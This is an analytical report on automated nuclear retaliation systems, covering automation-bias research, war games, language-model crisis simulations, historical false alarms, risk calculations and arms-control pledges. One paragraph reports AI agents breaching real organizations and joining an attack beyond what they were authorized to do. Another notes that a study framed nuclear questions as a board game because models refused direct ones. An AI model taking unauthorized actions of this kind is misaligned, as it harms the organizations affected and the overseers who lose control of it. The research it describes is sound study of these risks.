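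But shutting down an engine is the cautious choice for a pilot, because an airliner can fly without it and a real fire could destroy the aircraft. A launch officer who made the equivalent error would kill millions of people. He might demand far more evidence than a pilot would, or he might follow the drill because he had practised it hundreds of times. The simulator study cannot show which he would do, and its pilots were busy flying an aircraft, while a duty officer has little else to watch.

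People's trust in AI also depends on their experience with it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

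This is a reason to train officers thoroughly in how a warning system fails, because a short course on only how to operate it might leave them in the most trusting group. However, the participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures of aircraft, with no commander, launch procedure or fear of an incoming attack. Horowitz and Kahn also discuss earlier research that found people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile warning in 1983, is an encouraging example, but one case cannot show how most officers would act.

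Few experiments have combined AI, nuclear decisions and experienced officials. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that governments and funders should pay for many more war games in which people and machines work together under pressure. It mentions the Institute for Security and Technology's tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command systems. Such a discussion can reveal dangers its organizers had missed, but to measure automation bias, they would need to give similar teams the same warning, tell some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a person, and compare the teams' responses.

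### A war game about hacking nuclear command

A dead hand would also have to withstand attacks on its software. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how people behave when one side may be able to hack the other's NC3. Their war game had 580 players, including military officers, government officials and academics from several parts of the world. Some teams learned that their own command system might be vulnerable, and some that they could hack the enemy's.

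The researchers wanted to know whether uncertainty about hacking would push players into striking first or make them more careful. They also considered whether players confident in their cyber weapons would attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

Fear of being hacked gave the players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Schneider and colleagues worried more about overconfidence among teams that had a cyber weapon. Many of these teams used the weapon, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, and in one scenario 11 to 21 percent of them launched a nuclear attack.

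Vulnerability had the slower and less obvious effect of encouraging some teams to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. This is some of the only experimental evidence on what might lead people to choose a dead hand, and it fits the Soviet Union's reasons for building Perimeter. But a country that automates because it fears hackers gives them a more valuable target, since they might then be able to start a launch with a false signal without having to fool a person.

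The percentages may be based on few cases. Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, that she generally puts players in groups of four to six and gives each player a role, such as head of state or finance minister. If this game did the same, its 580 players would make only about 100 to 145 groups, and only some of those groups held a cyber weapon. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them more willing to launch. The comparison between teams is more reliable than any team's rate of nuclear use.

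In a follow-up article in the Texas National Security Review, Schneider (2026) argues that concentrating information or authority in a few central points makes a command network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Complicated networks that mix nuclear and conventional functions make accidental or unintended use more likely. A dead hand that combined its sensor reports and launch authority in one bunker would be centralized in this way. Building many copies of it would remove the single target but would add equipment that could malfunction.

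### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, several researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the first study to attract wide attention, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common. The same year as Rivera's study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

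Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much longer simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose its actual one. It had 30 options, adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and notified only that model.

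In 95 percent of the games, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear strikes, which use smaller weapons on or near a battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised its choice from a lower level. Claude never reached it, though it often threatened to.

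Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent retreat. The other side reduced its level of escalation after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing.

In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time. Payne suspects that its training in restraint gives way when defeat looks certain. Because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other features.

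### How the rules shaped the results

The simulation's rules encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully generally gained territory, so a model that made concessions would usually have lost territory. A side that gained enough territory won outright. The models did not see the numerical scores attached to their options, but they could see the results of earlier turns and learn from them. Nuclear strikes also weakened both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not depend on how many people had died.

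The role descriptions also encouraged escalation. One described a leader as unpredictable, prone to dramatic gestures and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that warning when explaining why it had to press its advantage. Payne replies that the models behaved differently despite reading the same profiles. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going past nuclear signalling.

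His reply is good evidence that the choice of model matters. It does not show how often any model would use nuclear weapons under different rules, and Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison. He also warns against reading too much into individual percentages, because there were only 21 games. The three cases of all-out war are far too few to rank the models by danger, especially as two depended on an accident rate he chose.

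Two studies from August 2026 used simpler questions and many more trials. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by international relations experts. In half of them, the model faced a crisis and had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

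All eight models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of crisis answers, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea but only about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real differences between the countries' strategies. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers examined closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

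In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) designed a situation in which nuclear use carried no military risk. Nine language models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, and deliberately left civilians and morality out of the instructions.

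In one version, Alpha was certain to win without a launch. When prompted in English, four of the nine models still launched in all 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral duty or lost lives, although the instructions had not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have influenced the model, but he could not inspect its training data. The language made little difference to models that launched almost every time.

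GPT-5.2 took part in all three recent studies, with strikingly different results.

| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a long crisis in which escalation gains territory | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 9 times out of 14 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a short crisis scenario | Recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers |
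| Touchent | Choose the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | Launched in all 90 English runs |

The rates are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game but only one when it answers a single question. No single rate measures GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. It launched most readily when the task was framed as a game with a winner and a launch carried no penalty. Touchent framed his question as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model may treat a question framed this way much as a person treats a game of chess, without considering the deaths a real strike would cause.

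Jensen and colleagues probably asked the questions closest to those a government analyst might put to a model, but the models had to choose from a fixed list that left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers later added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. The researchers also had no answers from human experts, so nobody can tell whether people would have recommended fewer nuclear threats.

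### How a language model differs from a rule-based dead hand

A rule-based dead hand checks a short list of fixed conditions and gives the same result whenever the readings are the same. Engineers can inspect the rule in advance. A faulty sensor could still trigger a launch, but a change in the wording used to describe the crisis will not.

A language model's answer depends on all of its input, including details irrelevant to whether an attack has happened, and usually on some built-in randomness. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Engineers could reduce this inconsistency by turning the randomness off, though a small change in wording might still change the answer. Consistency alone would not make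 a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in crises, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

This unpredictability would make a language model a poor choice for a dead hand, even for a government that cared only about deterrence, because a rival could not be sure that holding back would keep it safe or that an attack would bring retaliation.

The models' task in these experiments also differed from a dead hand's. They played leaders deciding how far to escalate while the government was still functioning, whereas a dead hand determines whether an attack has already occurred and then carries out an instruction. None of the three recent studies was designed to test whether a model would retaliate after its country's leaders had died, or whether it could recognize a false warning from raw sensor data. A model that escalated readily in Payne's game might do either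 task well or badly.

For the same reason, the results have little bearing on Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. They would be relevant if engineers used a language model to judge which of the president's prepared scenarios an attack most resembled, because the model's judgement could depend on how another program had summarized the attack.

Experiments with language models matter more for AI that advises people than for AI that launches weapons, because a staff officer might ask a model to summarize a crisis or list possible responses long before anyone considered letting it launch a weapon. DeepSeek, the least consistent model on the crisis questions that Jensen and colleagues asked, gave nuclear recommendations in some answers and non-nuclear ones in others on 42 percent of the questions. Two officers who asked it the same question could bring their commander opposite advice, and neither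 would know unless they compared notes or asked again.

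## False alarms and system failures: how an automated system would have met them

Every known false warning of nuclear attack has reached a person who could reject it. One can ask what a machine would have done with the same information in five of the best-known cases, which occurred between 1960 and 1995.

How an automated system would have responded to a false alarm or system failure depends on its trigger. An explosion-triggered system, like Perimeter in most insiders' accounts, responds only after detecting nuclear explosions and losing contact with the leadership. A warning-triggered system, like Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, responds to reports of incoming missiles. This comparison assumes that leaders have already switched the system on and that nobody can stop it.

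### The moon over Greenland, 1960

In 1960 the United States opened a radar station at Thule, in northern Greenland, to detect Soviet ballistic missiles. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study by Ray, dates the station's initial operating capability to 1 October. Four days later the station reported what looked like missiles.

The radar had detected the moon. An echo from a missile at the edge of the radar's range, about 2,500 nautical miles, returns in roughly 0.03 seconds, while an echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, and the equipment probably matched the moon's echo to one of them and so placed the object far too close.

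Wainstein gives a calm account of the alarm in *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a declassified 1975 history. The system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC) treated the alarm as false. Time magazine adds that the computers also showed no point of origin for the objects, whereas a real missile would have both a launch point and an impact point.

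Later retellings are more dramatic and disagree with one another. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens of missiles, while Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* says there were nearly 1,000 and credits a NORAD officer with doubting the alarm because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. If that figure is right, it shows why it would be dangerous to let a program launch above a set level of confidence. The designers had not considered the moon, and the figure could reflect only the possibilities they had considered.

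The Air Force had also put the Thule station on duty without its tracking radar, which was supposed to reduce false alarms. The Air Force's 1957 requirements called for a network that rejected false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but a spending limit delayed the radar, and workers did not finish it until July 1961.

### A test attack on the live display, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter, which was that a simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning system.

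Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed something wrong within a minute, because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, although the president was not aboard.

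UPI (2019) blames the false alarm on an officer who loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the tape story a distortion. Test software had somehow moved onto the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. Brown nonetheless assured Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had eliminated any chance of a repeat.

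It is unclear how close President Carter came to being told of the alarm. Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later defense secretary, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. By this account, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and three calls are hard to fit into an alarm that lasted less than six minutes. *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) describes a night-time call to Odom about a different false alarm, on 3 October, so Brzezinski or Gates may have merged the two.

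Accounts also differ on how the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that ICBM crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

### Zeros and twos, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

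*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes a false alarm on 3 June. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later many more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

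Air Force personnel told the investigators that all the command posts recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were being shown different attacks.

Even so, the response continued. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference also set off preparations for the Pacific commander's airborne command post to take off. It did so after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

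Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC sent its crews to their bombers a second time. Outside engineers concluded that the chip had caused the false warnings, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war, since people had evaluated the data correctly and many more steps stood between starting an engine and dropping a bomb. But their list of repairs shows that NORAD had previously had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and that SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. SAC later told him to compare NORAD's warning with the sensor data first, under most conditions.

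### Five missiles, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of an American Minuteman ICBM, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was valid. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov said he doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. In *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, Murray quotes Petrov's explanation from a 2010 interview: "We are wiser than the computers. We created them."

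Much of this story comes from Petrov himself. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. Because of his decision, they did not have to choose whether to wait after receiving a false report.

### A research rocket from Norway, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected it and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have started an attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might have blinded its radars before the main force arrived.

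The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After several minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Yeltsin had political reasons to make the episode sound dramatic, so it is uncertain how seriously he and his commanders took the threat.

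Unlike the missiles in the other four alarms, the rocket the radar detected was real, and the operators had to work out what it was for.

### Replaying the alarms

The table compares an explosion-triggered system with two versions of a warning-triggered one. The first version accepts a report from a single source. The second reads the sensors directly and launches only if satellites and radar agree.

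| Alarm | Explosion-triggered | Warning-triggered, one source | Warning-triggered, satellites and radar must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | No launch | Probable launch, unless the program required predicted impact points | No launch; no warning satellites were in service |
| Test data, 1979 | No launch | Launch, if it used NORAD's processed data | No launch |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | No launch | Launch, if it used the messages sent to SAC | No launch |
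| Sunlight, 1983 | No launch | Launch, if five missiles were enough | No launch |
| Research rocket, 1995 | No launch | Possible launch, if one missile was enough | Uncertain, because the rocket was real |

The explosion-triggered system would not have launched in any of these cases because nothing exploded. This is strong evidence that false reports of missiles would not trigger it, but the cases cannot show how it would respond to a false report of an explosion.

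The version that requires warnings from both satellites and radar also does well. It might have done better than SAC, which started its bombers' engines twice in four days because of the same fault. People rejected most of these alarms by noticing that a second source had detected nothing, and a computer can check that faster than an officer can telephone NORAD.

But the right rule is easy to choose after the event. In May 1980, a programmer who copied SAC's procedures would have written a program that responded to any indication of attack. Engineers added filters to exclude the moon only after it had caused an alarm. The next fault may be one that no rule covers. Brown recognized this when he warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

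Requiring two sensors to agree also offers little protection when the missiles are real but harmless. On 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles during a submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that one of them might reach an area that appeared to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A satellite and a radar could both have correctly detected this launch. An automated system would have avoided a mistake only by waiting for a better track, which would have used up some of the time that automation is meant to save.

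Newer software would help with some of these alarms. Agahi describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. Such a program might well have rejected the moon. Other software could look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. But the 1979 data came from a simulation built to resemble an attack, and the 1980 fault occurred after the computers had analysed the sensor data. In 1995 an accurate classifier would have identified the object as a rocket, which the Russians already knew. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that AI may lack.

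### What could deceive a system that waits for explosions

Explosion sensors can fail too. In the early 1960s the United States installed the Bomb Alarm System around 97 targets at home and at the missile-warning radars in Greenland and Alaska. Each site had three optical sensors that responded to the heat of a nuclear blast and reported by telegraph line. According to Wainstein, the system suffered outages and false alarms, and depended on the public electricity supply. A power cut could therefore have disabled sensors and disrupted communications at the same time.

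Natural events can produce some of the same effects as a nuclear explosion. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 released as much energy as several hundred kilotons of TNT, with a bright flash and a damaging blast wave. It produced no burst of nuclear radiation, so a system with working radiation sensors should have been able to distinguish it from a nuclear explosion.

A real nuclear explosion that is not an enemy attack is harder to deal with. In January 1968 an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice a few miles from Thule. Conventional explosives in the bombs went off but did not set off a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion might have destroyed the radar station and its communications just as the explosion sensors reported a blast. To officers elsewhere, this would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

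Terrorists could satisfy both conditions with one bomb. If it exploded in the capital and killed the government, the system would correctly detect both a nuclear blast and a loss of contact. It would then retaliate against whichever country its designers had chosen in advance. The same could happen if an accidental explosion elsewhere coincided with a communications failure, or if a third country attacked.

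Designers could reduce this danger by requiring several explosions in widely separated places. That would rule out most accidents and terrorist attacks but would also let an enemy destroy the leadership with one or two warheads without triggering retaliation. A duty officer with a radio might learn that only one city had been hit, which is one reason to keep people in the bunker.

The system would also need to rely on physical sensors instead of reports from other computers. During the June 1980 alarm, according to Brown's memo to Carter, one display showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed. If a program had taken reported impacts as proof of explosions, a faulty chip would have met one of its two conditions.

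### Hacking and deliberate deception

In 1979 and 1980, false data entered the warning system downstream of the sensors. An intruder who reached the same part of the network might cause a similar alarm on purpose. Hays warns that replacing old analog equipment with digital systems creates new vulnerabilities to cyberattack and electronic interference, and makes suppliers' security more important.

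An enemy would have more reason to stop a dead hand from working during a real attack than to trick it into firing on them. Hart and Goldwater worried that officers busy searching for the source of erroneous data might respond badly to an attack that followed. A machine that launches only when its sources agree would be vulnerable in a similar way, because an enemy could prevent a launch by corrupting one source.

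The attacker most likely to want a false launch is a third party, such as a terrorist group or a country that would benefit from a war between two others. A warning-triggered system that relied on one data link would be the easiest to deceive. To deceive an explosion-triggered system, the attacker would have to make it lose contact with the leadership and produce convincing evidence of nuclear blasts. Faking heat, pressure and radiation at several distant sensors would be very difficult. Altering the sensors' readings in transit might be easier, so separate sensors are much less useful if they all report through the same network.

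General-purpose AI agents could create a different problem, because they choose their own steps and use software tools, and so may take actions that their operators never authorized. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. In August METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. A classifier that only labels radar tracks as missiles or harmless objects may give the wrong label, but it has no way to access other networks. These incidents are a strong reason to keep agents away from launch systems, but they are not evidence about how accurately a classifier would recognize a missile.

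### How often warnings are false

Hart and Goldwater published some of the few official figures. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors. They held another 147, about 98 a year, to evaluate possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack.

Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. A piece of a decaying rocket body caused the one in October 1979, and the others followed the test data, the Soviet submarine exercise and the faulty chip. Four conferences in the roughly 21 months before the senators reported is about 2.3 a year. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly have been from 0.6 to 5.8 a year, assuming that alarms occur independently and at a steady rate.

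The number of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as one. NORAD officials estimated that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980. In a 1958 test of the radar line that watched for Soviet bombers, one type of radar set off some 9,750 automatic alarms, and evaluators considered only 14 percent genuine. Another type sometimes produced four false alarms a minute, and its operators stopped trusting it. Modern sensors and computers are very different, so none of these rates can be applied directly to a system built today.

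An unknown number of other cases remain secret. The public did not learn of a false alert on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. Much less is public about Soviet and Russian alarms, and almost nothing about China's.

The record is also biased toward alarms that ended well, because if one had caused a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Even without this bias, the lack of any mistaken nuclear launch between 1960 and 2026 would be weak evidence that the risk is very small. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials (here, 66 years), gives an upper limit of about 4.5 percent a year.

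### How safe a dead hand would have to be

Suppose a country faces a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear attack each year, and a dead hand would reduce that chance by a fifth. The system then lowers the yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points, which prevents one attack every 5,000 years on average. If an accidental launch would be as bad as an attack, the system is worth having only if it adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accidental launch.

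If crises keep the system active for two weeks a year, it will be active for a total of about 190 years in 5,000 calendar years (5,000 × 2/52). To stay within a limit of one false launch per 5,000 calendar years, it can therefore produce no more than one in roughly 200 years of active time.

That would be hard to achieve because a warning-triggered system would face many alarms in 200 years. At the 1979–80 rate of 2.3 serious alarms a year, it would face about 430 in 190 active years, and could respond wrongly to only one. That rate is uncertain, so the number of alarms could be as low as 120 or as high as 1,100. If the system also had to judge the less serious possible threats, it would face about 19,000.

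To show with 95 percent confidence that an automated system made fewer than one mistake in 430 alarms, engineers would need to test it on about 1,300 real alarms without an error. At the old rate of alarms, that would take nearly 600 years. Simulations would be quicker, but engineers could not use them to find mistakes in the simulations themselves.

An explosion-triggered system has a much better chance of meeting the standard. If the country had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion, and half of these explosions also cut off the leadership, the system would launch by mistake once in 20,000 years of active time, about 100 times less often than the limit. These figures are guesses and leave out hacking and faulty sensors, but those would have to cause mistaken launches far more often than such explosions do for the system to exceed the limit.

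The result changes with the assumptions:

| Yearly risk of attack | Reduction from the dead hand | Active time required per false launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One fifth | About 190 years |
| 0.1% | One twentieth | About 770 years |
| 1% | One fifth | About 19 years |
| 0.1% | None | No false launch is acceptable |

A country with secure submarines is probably closer to the second row than the first, because a dead hand adds less to its deterrent. The third row is the most favourable to automation, but a country in that much danger would spend more time in crises, so its system would be active for more than two weeks a year.

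The calculation also favors the dead hand by assuming that two weeks of operation can remove a fifth of the year's risk. That is plausible only if nearly all the danger comes in crises and leaders recognize them in time. Crises may also bring more false alarms, as rivals move their forces, test missiles and jam each other's sensors. If serious alarms were five times as common in those two weeks, a warning-triggered system would have to make fewer than one mistake per 2,000 alarms.

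### The cost of a larger war

A dead hand can do enormous harm even if it never malfunctions. If an enemy attacks despite the threat, the system makes retaliation more likely, and retaliation would cause further deaths.

To include this cost, count the harm from the original attack as 1 and the extra harm from retaliation as *w*. In the earlier example of a country vulnerable to decapitation, a dead hand raised the chance of retaliation from 36 to 84 percent. If *p* is the yearly risk of attack without the system, the expected harm is

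without a dead hand: *p*(1 + 0.36*w*)

with a dead hand: 0.8*p*(1 + 0.84*w*)

Ignoring accidents, the dead hand therefore reduces expected harm by *p*(0.2 − 0.312*w*). This reaches zero when *w* is about 0.64, so if the harm from retaliation is more than about 64 percent as bad as the original attack, the dead hand increases expected harm even if it never launches by mistake.

The next table applies this to a 0.1 percent yearly risk of attack and a system that is active for two weeks a year. It assumes that an accidental launch would bring a full nuclear reply, so the total harm from an accident is 1 + *w*.

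| Extra harm from retaliation (*w*) | Highest acceptable chance of accidental launch per year | Active time required per false launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | About 190 years |
| 0.25 | 0.0098% | About 390 years |
| 0.5 | 0.0029% | About 1,300 years |
| 1 | None | The system does net harm even without accidents |

The choice of *w* is partly moral. Someone who values lives in both countries equally, and expects the two strikes to kill similar numbers, would set it at about 1. A government that cared only about its own people would set it lower, though probably not at zero, because of fallout and the danger of further strikes. It might choose a negative value if it expected retaliation to destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired. An explosion-triggered system is less likely to destroy them, because it retaliates only after the attack has landed, when the enemy has had time to launch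 more of its missiles.

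## Laws, pledges and what a prohibition would achieve

A government that counts only its own people's deaths might build a dead hand even if it did the world more harm than good. The main argument for an international rule is that other countries would suffer from a mistaken launch but have no say in the decision to build the system.

No nuclear-armed state has accepted a binding ban on automated nuclear retaliation. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would rule out a dead hand by banning all nuclear weapons. It had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), but none of them has nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers have instead made political promises to keep people in charge of launches.

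### The pledges of 2022 and 2024

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised in a United Nations working paper to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. Shanahan, who quotes the paper, notes that it does not mention AI. The promise therefore applies to any machine, even a simple switch wired to a blast sensor.

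The US State Department put similar words into the first draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of guidelines for governments. The final version contains nothing about nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed, in a non-binding statement, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan wrote in 2025 that it was uncertain whether later governments would follow it up and that formal agreements were unlikely in the near term. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, but it is unclear whether it will cover nuclear launch decisions.

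The 2024 American and Chinese statement covers less than the 2022 pledge. Suppose a computer assesses an attack by itself, a president approves the response it suggests, and the missiles then launch without crews. The 2024 statement would allow this because a person made the decision. The 2022 pledge would seem to forbid it, because nobody took part in the assessment that informed the president or in the launch that carried out the order.

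### American policy and law

In 2023, members of Congress tried to write into law the Pentagon's existing policy of keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear launches, according to Engadget's *US lawmakers introduce bill to prevent AI-controlled nuclear launches*. Truthdig's *Senate Bill Aims to Prevent AI from Launching Nuclear Weapons* traces the policy to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of American nuclear strategy. A later president can change such a policy without the approval of Congress.

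Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed a stronger rule. The US Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have prohibited spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control". The bill also covered selecting targets, according to AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, an entry in an AI legislation database that lists the bill as defunct. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it in the House. Fox News reported that Markey also offered the ban as an amendment.

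Congress did pass a weaker provision in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, a statement of policy rather than a ban on spending. It says that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Because that principle concerns how the decision is carried out, an automatic system that sent a valid launch order to missile crews might comply, since the crews would still have to turn their keys.

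A spending ban would be harder to evade. An automatic launch system would take years to build and test, and the Pentagon would need money from Congress throughout. Officials could hide part of the work in a secret budget, but they would need contractors and colleagues to help them break the law. Congress could repeal the ban if a crisis made a dead hand seem necessary.

### Votes at the United Nations

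Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, says that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, which would mean that China abstained.

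The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that command systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Despite the word "demands", such resolutions are recommendations and do not bind governments.

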